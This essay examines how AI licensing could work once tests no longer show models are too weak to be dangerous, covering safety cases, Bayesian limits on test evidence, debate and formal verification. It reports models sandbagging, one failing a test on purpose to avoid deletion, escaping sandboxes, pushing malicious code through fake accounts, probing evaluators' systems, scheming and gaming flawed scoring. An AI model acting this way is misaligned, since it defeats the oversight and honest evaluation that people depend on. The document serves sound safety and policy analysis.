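# Licensing advanced AI when tests can no longer show that a model is too weak to be dangerous

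## How a model is shown to be safe by showing what it cannot do

Under proposed licensing rules for advanced AI, a developer would need government permission before building or releasing a highly capable model, and would have to give officials evidence that the model is safe. So far the usual evidence has been that models are too weak to do serious harm, but this will stop being true as models improve. Once a model clearly could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, its developer has to argue that it will not, and there is no established method for proving that. A strict approval rule might then stop development, or officials might loosen the rule so that approvals continue.

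### Licences and the burden of proof

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing from registration. Registration tells a government who is doing what, so that it can react when something goes wrong, and takes little more than filling in a form. Licensing requires a review before the activity can begin. In one of the paper's examples, a vaccine maker must send the US Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label, then wait for a review and sometimes an inspection before it can sell the vaccine. *AI Model Registries* (2024) also distinguishes licences, which determine who may carry out an activity, from mandatory standards, which govern how a company carries it out.

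The burden of proof matters most here. Under a licensing system, an activity is unlawful until the applicant proves otherwise, as Malgieri and Pasquale explained in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). They were concerned more with discrimination and inaccuracy than with catastrophe, but the rule works the same way for both. If the evidence about a model is inconclusive, a licensing authority keeps the model off the market, whereas a government that must first show danger has to leave it on.

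American laws and recent proposals range from voluntary sharing of models to emergency shutdown orders. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information and report incidents, but no official can block a release, as *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but the model would stay available until the order came. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators, and a Hoover Institution paper notes that the order explicitly rules out being read as authority for mandatory licensing.

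The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department would issue permits to work on "advanced" AI and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed.

### What an applicant would submit

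In several dangerous industries, the applicant submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

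Safety cases fit licensing well. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that nuclear, petrochemical and rail regulators approve a safety case before they grant a licence to build or operate. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the applicant shows otherwise.

A precise safety claim is hard to state for AI. A crash test works because engineers know roughly how cars crash. A general-purpose model is not built for a particular task, and Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator can set a standard for such a technology. Frequent updates add to the difficulty because each one can change how the model behaves.

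AI companies have mostly responded by assessing what a model can do instead of how it will be used. Their published safety policies name dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or make a stronger argument for safety. The company may proceed with a model that is below every threshold. Buhl and colleagues add that showing a model is below a threshold proves little unless the developer also shows that models below that threshold are safe.

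### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for a model's safety into four kinds, and illustrates them with ways to show that a robber will not steal a diamond.

There are four kinds of argument that a model is safe. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if its developer removed every restriction and gave the model away. A control argument is that monitoring and other restrictions keep a capable model from doing the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that a capable model would not do the harm even without restrictions, and it rests on evidence about how the model behaves when it has the chance to misbehave. In a deference argument, an AI adviser with a record of good judgement vouches for the model, though somebody must first make a trustworthiness argument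 about the adviser.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four kinds of argument in roughly this order as models grew more powerful. They also graded specific arguments on whether a developer could make them soon, how much confidence the arguments could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities, the main support for an inability argument, "strong" on the first two criteria and "weak" on the third.

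### One inability argument from start to finish

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) is the fullest published example, and it covers cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it as a proof of concept in a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and what was then called the AI Safety Institute. A complete safety case would also need arguments about biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control and other dangers.

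The argument begins with the harm. The developer wants to establish that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" without a number, on the ground that nobody can yet measure AI risk reliably enough to compare it with one. (Buhl and colleagues, sketching a case for illustration, did pick a number: a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people.)

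The next step splits attacks into familiar and novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before monitoring detects it, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, it cannot withdraw the model.

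For familiar attacks, the developer lists the routes to harm, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", the next tier up. The developer examines the easiest routes first, because a model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one.

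Evaluators cannot test this by attacking a power grid, so they use proxy tasks, usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set of challenges covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. Evaluators also need human baselines to interpret the scores, ideally from experiments in which people of each skill level attempt the same challenges with only internet search to help them.

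In the test itself, a person works through the challenges for some routes with the model's help. For other routes, the model works alone as an agent, because an attacker could build such an agent, and it might do better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

A low score is evidence of safety only if the evaluators got the best out of the model. When the attackers of concern are sophisticated, the template requires evaluators to use the strongest known methods: better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work through many steps, and extra training on suitable examples. They continue until further effort yields little. Somebody may still find a better technique after release, so the developer builds a safety margin into the pass mark. Buhl and colleagues sketch a margin that allows for a year of expected gains from prompting and tools, plus further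 training with over a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. Once real improvements have used up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

Suppose that apprentices solve 20 of 50 challenges. The developer sets the model's limit at 10 rather than 20, to leave room for prompting tricks that may be discovered later. With every known aid, the model solves 7. Because it falls short on these proxy tasks, the developer can conclude that it cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level by this route. If the same holds for the other routes, and the plan for novel attacks is sound, the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

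Each step in this argument can fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose challenges that the model happens to do badly. A hostile state might hold private data on software flaws and train the model further than the evaluators could. The model might also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of it. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), from the law firm CMS, reports that the AI Security Institute has since found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had seen no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, however, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. The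 template's main defence against sandbagging is extra training on worked solutions, because a model would find it hard to keep hiding an ability through that training.

### Why this form suits a regulator

Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood of the available arguments. It has an obvious appeal for officials who must sign off on a model, because the results can be counted. In a test that asks a model to retrieve a hidden string, for example, the model either succeeds or fails, and a computer can do the scoring. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* promoted the institute's test results to the public as the clearest data so far on what the most advanced systems can do.

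The argument does not depend on what the model wants. An official can assume the worst about the model and everyone who uses it, and the conclusion still holds, because bad intentions do not give a model abilities it lacks. It also largely avoids the difficulty that Guha and colleagues raised about general-purpose technology, because a regulator does not have to foresee each use of a model that could not do the harm even with every restriction removed. Where the tests leave doubt, the developer can add challenges or widen the margin.

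Buhl and colleagues report significant disagreement among experts about whether capability tests measure what they should, and *AI Model Registries* argued in 2024 that safety evaluation was still too immature to support licensing. But these disputes are about how well the measurement works, and both sides know what the developer is trying to measure.

### The licensing cliff

An inability argument describes a model at one moment and stops holding as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems, describes an extraordinary pace of development. Some companies have already reached thresholds they set for themselves. The licensing cliff is the point at which an approval rule loses its usual evidence because the model has become capable of serious harm.

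Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it is too weak, and better capability tests only confirm the danger. To argue instead that the model is trustworthy, the developer needs alignment evidence, which includes test results, training records or studies of the model's internals that bear on what the model tends to do. According to Clymer and colleagues, this evidence must establish that the model has behaved acceptably across a wide variety of reliable tests and that it will continue to do so after release, in situations no tester tried. They judged that a conservative version of this argument for advanced systems would probably require fundamental research advances.

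Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system until someone can produce an adequate safety case for it. This is cautious advice for a company, but in a licensing law it could become a moratorium that no legislature declared, because no applicant could meet the standard. The alternative is that officials change what counts as dangerous, or as safe enough, and keep approving systems that don't meet the original standard.

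### A test case

A licensing authority might receive an application for a model that experts agree could cause a catastrophe. The model has passed every alignment test anyone has given it, but its output during those tests often includes remarks that it may be under test. Nobody can read its goals directly, from its internals or by any other means.

The developer cannot make an inability argument for this test-case model, and deference would only move the question to the adviser. The case for trusting the model therefore rests on its test record. That record is as good as such a record can be, but the model's remarks cast doubt on it because they are a sign of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. A model that has good goals would pass the tests, but so might one that behaves well only when it suspects that someone is watching. The authority has no way to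 read the model's goals, so it cannot easily tell which kind it has.

Existing models come close to the test case in recognising evaluations, and they are harder to judge because they rarely mention it. IAPS cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, recognised four in five evaluations, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11 percent for its predecessor. An examiner who relied on the model's own remarks would have missed most of the cases in which it recognised an evaluation.

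## Why the inability argument runs out and what proof would have to replace it

Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases for advanced AI to argue that models were too weak to be dangerous. They did not expect this to remain the main argument, because models that keep improving will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds.

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, reached the same view by examining one danger, that a model used inside the company that built it might blackmail, bribe or persuade employees into lifting its restrictions or copying its weights to an outside server. While models are bad at this, tests can show it. Once they improve, the developer can rely on a control argument for a time, but that argument assumes human testers can invent attacks at least as good as the model's own, which is hard to defend once the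 model is comparable to human experts. After that the developer needs a trustworthiness argument.

Neither group thought developers knew how to make such an argument. According to Buhl and colleagues, the alternatives to inability had no well-established methods in 2024 and nobody had tried them under real conditions, although the stakes will be higher by the time anyone has to rely on them. Dassanayake and colleagues considered two sources of evidence. The first is the honeypot, a staged situation that gives the model both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a fictitious employee who holds useful passwords and has an obvious weakness. The second is the training record, which might show that manipulative behaviour became rarer as training penalised it. Evaluation awareness weakens both, because a model may recognise training as well as tests. Dassanayake and colleagues would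 use such evidence to support another argument, but would not yet base a safety case on it.

A trustworthiness argument also lacks an obvious safety margin. In the cyber example, the developer could set the limit well below the dangerous score because ability comes in degrees. But a model that would act against its operators in one rare situation may behave perfectly in every other, so even ten thousand good test results would not measure how close it is to acting against them.

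### Greenblatt's calculation

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defined a high-assurance safety case as an auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He set the limit for that risk at 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime.

That figure was his guess at the risk most people would find roughly acceptable if nothing were forcing the company to hurry. Delay has drawbacks too, since advanced AI might save lives, and he compared the figure with ordinary death rates: about 0.7% of people die each year, and about 0.2% of people under 50 in developed countries. He had some sympathy for a limit of 1%. He would also have preferred a single budget for the whole industry, because ten companies that each ran a 0.25% risk would together run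 a risk of nearly 2.5%.

Greenblatt applied this limit to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually any job a person can do remotely. The safety case would have to cover theft of the model, misalignment, and people inside the company using the model to seize power.

Greenblatt thought the company would have to protect the model's weights from theft by the world's most capable state hackers, even in their highest-priority operations. The research organisation RAND calls this security level 5. He doubted that any company could reach it within four years, especially without crippling its own productivity. His one exception was that weaker security might be enough if a thief could train a model from scratch more quickly and cheaply than steal one. Evidence that the model is aligned does not help against theft, because a thief can retrain a well-behaved model.

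The hard part of misalignment is scheming, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developer's and behaves well until it has a chance to act on them. Greenblatt considered a case where all the available evidence came out well: the model's design, its behaviour in tests, and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. He gave this case about a 15% chance, and said that even then he might see a 3% chance that the model was scheming.

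Getting from 3% to 0.25% takes more evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The rule works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

- Odds of scheming after the favourable evidence: 0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 0.0309
- Odds at the risk limit: 0.0025 / 0.9975 ≈ 0.0025
- Required change: 0.0309 / 0.0025 ≈ 12

The further evidence must therefore be about 12 times as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. (Greenblatt writes 13 to 1.) Suppose an honest model always passes some new test. A pass is then strong enough evidence only if a scheming model would fail at least 92% of the time. Ordinary behavioural tests fall far short, because a scheming model has every reason to pass. If it would pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the estimated probability of scheming only from 3% to 2.7%. Running more tests of the same type adds little, since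 a model that recognises one version as a test will probably recognise the next.

Monitoring and restrictions could instead supply the missing reduction in risk. Greenblatt estimated a chance of perhaps 40% that a company could not cut risk tenfold this way without becoming uncompetitive. He thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to reverse-engineer a whole model in time. Earlier AI systems might speed up the work, and on optimistic assumptions he estimated that they would add six years' worth of research. But five of those years would come from systems so capable that someone would first have to show they were not sabotaging the research.

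He gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of producing such a safety case if they built and used AI of this kind by early 2029.

These numbers are Greenblatt's own judgements, and he says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on what a person believed before looking at the evidence. His conclusion holds even for somebody four times as optimistic, who would start from 0.75% and still need evidence of about 3 to 1. The result is more sensitive to the risk limit. With a limit of 1%, the 3% estimate needs further evidence of only 3 to 1, and with a limit of 5% it needs none. Greenblatt agreed that a case for 5% was more viable, but thought it would probably still require level 5 security.

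Greenblatt did not expect companies to pause when they failed. A pause would have to last many years, and by then the company would no longer be a serious competitor. The managers of a relatively careful company would also conclude that they could do more good by staying in the race and using their models to reduce the danger from others, and he thought they would often be right. He doubted that companies would stop even if they believed they were imposing a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe, though some might if the figure were above 50%. He also thought governments were unlikely to force a pause in the near term.

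Under a licensing law, the regulator would make the choice instead of the company. If the regulator held to a limit like 0.25%, a company that was unlikely to make the safety case would be unlikely to get approval.

### How much a clean test record can prove

Testing runs into a statistical limit even when the model has nothing to hide. Suppose that a model has some fixed probability *p* of failing catastrophically in any one trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

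(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out, per trial | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 |
| 0.25% | 1,200 | 1,840 |
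| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

The upper rows look manageable for tests that a computer can run and score by itself, but other tests are slower. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest an example standard for an inability argument: 99% confidence that the model succeeds at each manipulation task less than 0.1% of the time. Meeting it requires about 4,600 attempts per task without one success, and they say that realistic tests of manipulation need human participants.

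A failure rate per trial also differs from the risk over a model's lifetime. Greenblatt's 0.25% covers everything a company's models ever do. Suppose a model will have a million opportunities to cause a catastrophe while in use. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe below 0.25%, its failure rate per opportunity must be under 2.5 in a billion. A developer who relied on testing alone would need 1.2 billion trials without a failure. If the model fails a trial and the developer retrains it, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

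All of this assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet in use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They write that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (By the formula above, a million miles gives 63% confidence in that bound, and 95% would take three million.) But if other motorists get used to driverless cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the test miles are no longer a fair sample of the conditions the car will face.

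People who want to misuse a model make this worse, because they search for situations where it fails instead of sampling at random. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around the safeguards on OpenAI's ChatGPT within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

A model that can tell when it is being tested breaks the assumption. Its clean results then come from situations it took for tests, and the bound applies only to those. If a developer ran 1,200 clean trials on a model that recognises four in five tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, only about 240 would show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the bound would loosen from 0.25% to 1.25%. Even 1.25% is optimistic, because it assumes that those 240 trials resemble real use in every other way. For the test-case model, which often remarks that it may be under test, three million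 more clean results of the same type would not answer the authority's question.

Researchers have therefore looked for arguments that do not depend on test results alone. Some try to show that training left the model no reason to be dishonest, and others try to prove mathematically that the system's actions are safe.

### Training a model through debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute, present what they describe as the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument. Their main evidence is a theory of what a training method rewards, whereas earlier sketches relied mostly on tests.

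In the sketch, a somewhat superhuman model does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The model runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send in a question. The model works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take people a week or two, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

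People may be unable to judge such work directly, so the company trains the model by having two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right. In the sketch's version, one system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. They argue over a disputed claim, breaking it down further until they reach a point simple enough for a human, or a model that imitates human judgement, to decide. The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. The hope is that good debaters will foresee where the other paths lead, much as one game of Go between strong players gives evidence of who is better.

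The safety case then has to establish four things. Training must have brought both debaters close to their best possible play. At that level of play, honesty must be the winning strategy, so that the model answers wrongly in no more than a small fraction of cases. Training must continue while the model is in use, to keep the error rate from rising. The model must be used only in settings where that many errors cannot add up to a disaster.

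The last step is arithmetic. If the model takes 10,000 actions in one run and at most one in a thousand is bad, it will take at most about ten bad actions. Sabotage that needs fifty bad actions is then practically out of reach, but the argument fails if five are enough. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues treat every error as if a skilled enemy had chosen it. Their calculation works only if the model cannot coordinate its errors across runs, which is one reason for resetting the data centre.

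The argument assumes that the model explores enough during training. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used here, strengthens only what the model tries. A model that never tries a certain honest counterargument is never rewarded for it, and could in this way keep a dishonest habit through training. The developer therefore needs evidence that the model is not holding back. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues list several ideas for getting this evidence, but say that they do not yet know how to get it and call this a major gap. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) later built models that resisted reinforcement learning on chosen tasks, and concluded that sufficiently capable models might come to do the same.

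Other parts of the argument are also uncertain. A dishonest debater might win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in any practical amount of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes prover-estimator debate as a remedy. The method is useful only for questions whose answers stay the same when the estimated probabilities change slightly, though an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument when that condition fails. The human judgements at the bottom of the tree must also be free of serious systematic error. In experiments, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but it has not reliably helped when the debaters and the judge had the same information, which is closer to the situation of a person judging a more intelligent machine.

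Correct verdicts might not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater who makes only true claims can still influence the judge in ways unrelated to the verdict, by choosing which claims to present and how.

For licensing, the argument's greatest limitation is that it only covers settings where no single error is catastrophic. Further training can correct a model that makes many small errors, but it comes too late after a catastrophe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not meet this condition, and they have only early ideas for extending the argument. A developer might one day use it to justify running a research model in a sealed data centre, but it would not support the public release of a model that could help cause a catastrophe with one answer. Even for the sealed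 data centre, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues judge that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to offer the type of assurance that engineers give for aircraft and nuclear plants. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They call their approach "guaranteed safe AI", and it has three parts:

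- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not.

Such a proof would cover every situation the world model describes, including those no tester thought of. It would also hold whether or not the AI suspected a test, because it concerns what the system can do in each situation and does not rely on a sample of its behaviour.

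The guarantee is only as good as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model has at most a probability *e* of being wrong at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *e*)^*n*. To keep the risk under 0.25% over a thousand steps, the world model can be wrong in no more than about 2.5 steps per million. Engineers can approach that accuracy for an aircraft's control system, but a general-purpose AI system deals with people, companies and governments, which nobody can describe nearly as accurately.

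Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can allow for a range of things that a person might do, without predicting which, and the verifier can check that the system is safe in every case. They add that every other approach to safety also rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. Finally, they argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This last answer is weaker than the others, because a safety proof has to cover every path the system might take, while a plan needs to work along only one.

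The specification is difficult too. A rule that a robot must not hit anyone is fairly easy to write in mathematical form, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. If the developer uses a simpler measure in place of harm, a capable system may satisfy the measure and still do harm.

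In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York doubt that formal proof can work for general-purpose neural networks, given long-standing concerns that it is impractical for much simpler software. Their objection applies most strongly to proofs about the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a system in which the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, which doesn't require understanding how the network works. Better automated proof-writing would make this easier, but it would not make the world model more accurate.

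The approach is most convincing for narrow jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials. Such protections would limit the harm a dangerous model could do, and a regulator could ask for them without deciding whether the model is trustworthy.

### The objection from safety engineering

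In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan also make a more basic complaint, that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries and left out most of what makes it work. In a typical AI safety case, the developer concentrates on the moment of release and reports that it looked for problems and did not find enough to matter. To show that an aircraft is safe, its maker relies on a record of engineering decisions, made from the first design onwards, that reduced the chance of a crash. The maker runs tests as well, but does not treat the lack of a crash during them as proof of safety.

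They would have AI developers work in the same way. Before building a model, the developer would list the hazards and work out how each might cause harm. It would remove the hazards it could, for example by changing the training data or choosing a different design. It would then make the remaining ones less likely or less severe, write down what risk was left, and name a person responsible for deciding whether to accept that risk or spend more to reduce it. This work would continue until the developer retired the model.

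One example is a model that could help somebody make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The ability comes partly from relevant material in the training data, and the developer cannot find and remove all of it because the dataset is so large. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is imperfect, so the developer adds another safeguard by having the model reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone then has to take responsibility for the risks that remain, including any new problems the safeguards create, such as a model that flatters its users more.

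Such a record would let a licensing authority examine what a test report leaves out, such as whether the training methods rewarded deception and whether the company rejected a safer design because it performed less well. A company would also find it harder to assemble a flattering case in the last weeks before a release.

The method does not remove the difficulty with scheming. One of the two hazards that Feakins, Habli and Morgan work through is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. To show that a safeguard against it has worked, the developer still needs evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is checking. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that AI has no equivalent of the established international standard with which carmakers can compare the remaining risk.

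To decide how much remaining risk to accept, they point to a principle from British safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may go ahead once any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. They use this principle partly because ordinary risk assessment multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. The severity of the end of humanity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability of it would rule out every model.

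In other industries, however, the test of what is reasonably practicable usually applies only to risks below a ceiling. In the common arrangement that Buhl and colleagues describe, a risk above the ceiling is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. To apply the test to a highly capable model, a licensing authority would first need to know that the chance of catastrophic misalignment was below the ceiling, which neither test results nor current theory can establish. Without a ceiling, a developer could obtain a licence by showing that it had taken every reasonable precaution, however large the remaining risk.

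## What experiments show about the alignment of capable models

Without an accepted way to prove that a capable model is aligned, a licensing authority would have to judge it largely from experiments. In 2026 researchers tested several models for which an inability argument was already failing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, for example, describes a model that could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons if its safeguards were removed. Anthropic releases its strongest models as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted organisations.

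### Behaviour in tests

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested whether it would stay inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that testers had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%.

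A licensing authority could conclude that Mythos 5.2 oversteps far less often than Mythos 5 in scenarios like these, though it still does so 3.1% of the time, down from 39%. The drop could reflect better training or a better ability to recognise tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had already disagreed over these two explanations in October, when they compared newer models with Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

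That comparison followed a serious incident. The institute had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the challenge in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The AI Security Institute (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

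Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

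A licensing authority should give bad results more weight than good ones, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. A model that attacks people in a test because it has convinced itself they are simulated might do the same to real people.

Anthropic also searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cyberattacks. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four cases and no others as severe.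 In all four, a configuration error had given the model internet access, although its instructions described a simulation without it.

Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything, so dividing the four cases by that total would understate the failure rate, and the formula for clean trials in the previous section cannot bound the risk. The search is still useful to a regulator, because a model that often attacked outside systems would probably have produced more than four cases. The authority might want someone else to repeat the search, though, since a Claude model reviewed the transcripts.

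Published rates of bad behaviour also depend on how much of it testers catch. The AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts. One attempt set off a security alert. A configuration error had made a cyber challenge impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

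Other experiments look for types of failure without measuring how common they are. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put models in charge of tasks in high-stakes simulations and found cases in which the models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. An authority could use such cases to decide what every applicant must test for, but not to estimate the risk from a particular model.

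### When the model suspects a test

In some evaluations, models now almost always suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of cases in one AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

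A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic has looked for signs of this in automated audits, in which an AI investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript. A judge then scores, out of 10, how strongly awareness of a test is connected to something the model chose to do. A score of 6 or more means the judge saw a link to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that scored at least 6 was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

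*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that collects these figures, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might become more careful or less careful. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real people partly because it had decided that they were not real.

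Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), did measure an effect in a small experiment. Peralice took a honeypot in which models tend to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the start of the instructions, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

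Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaws. Overall, it seemed to lie and exploit weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a regulator who saw only the honeypot scores would credit Fable 5.2 with an improvement over Opus 5.5 that largely disappears in ordinary work.

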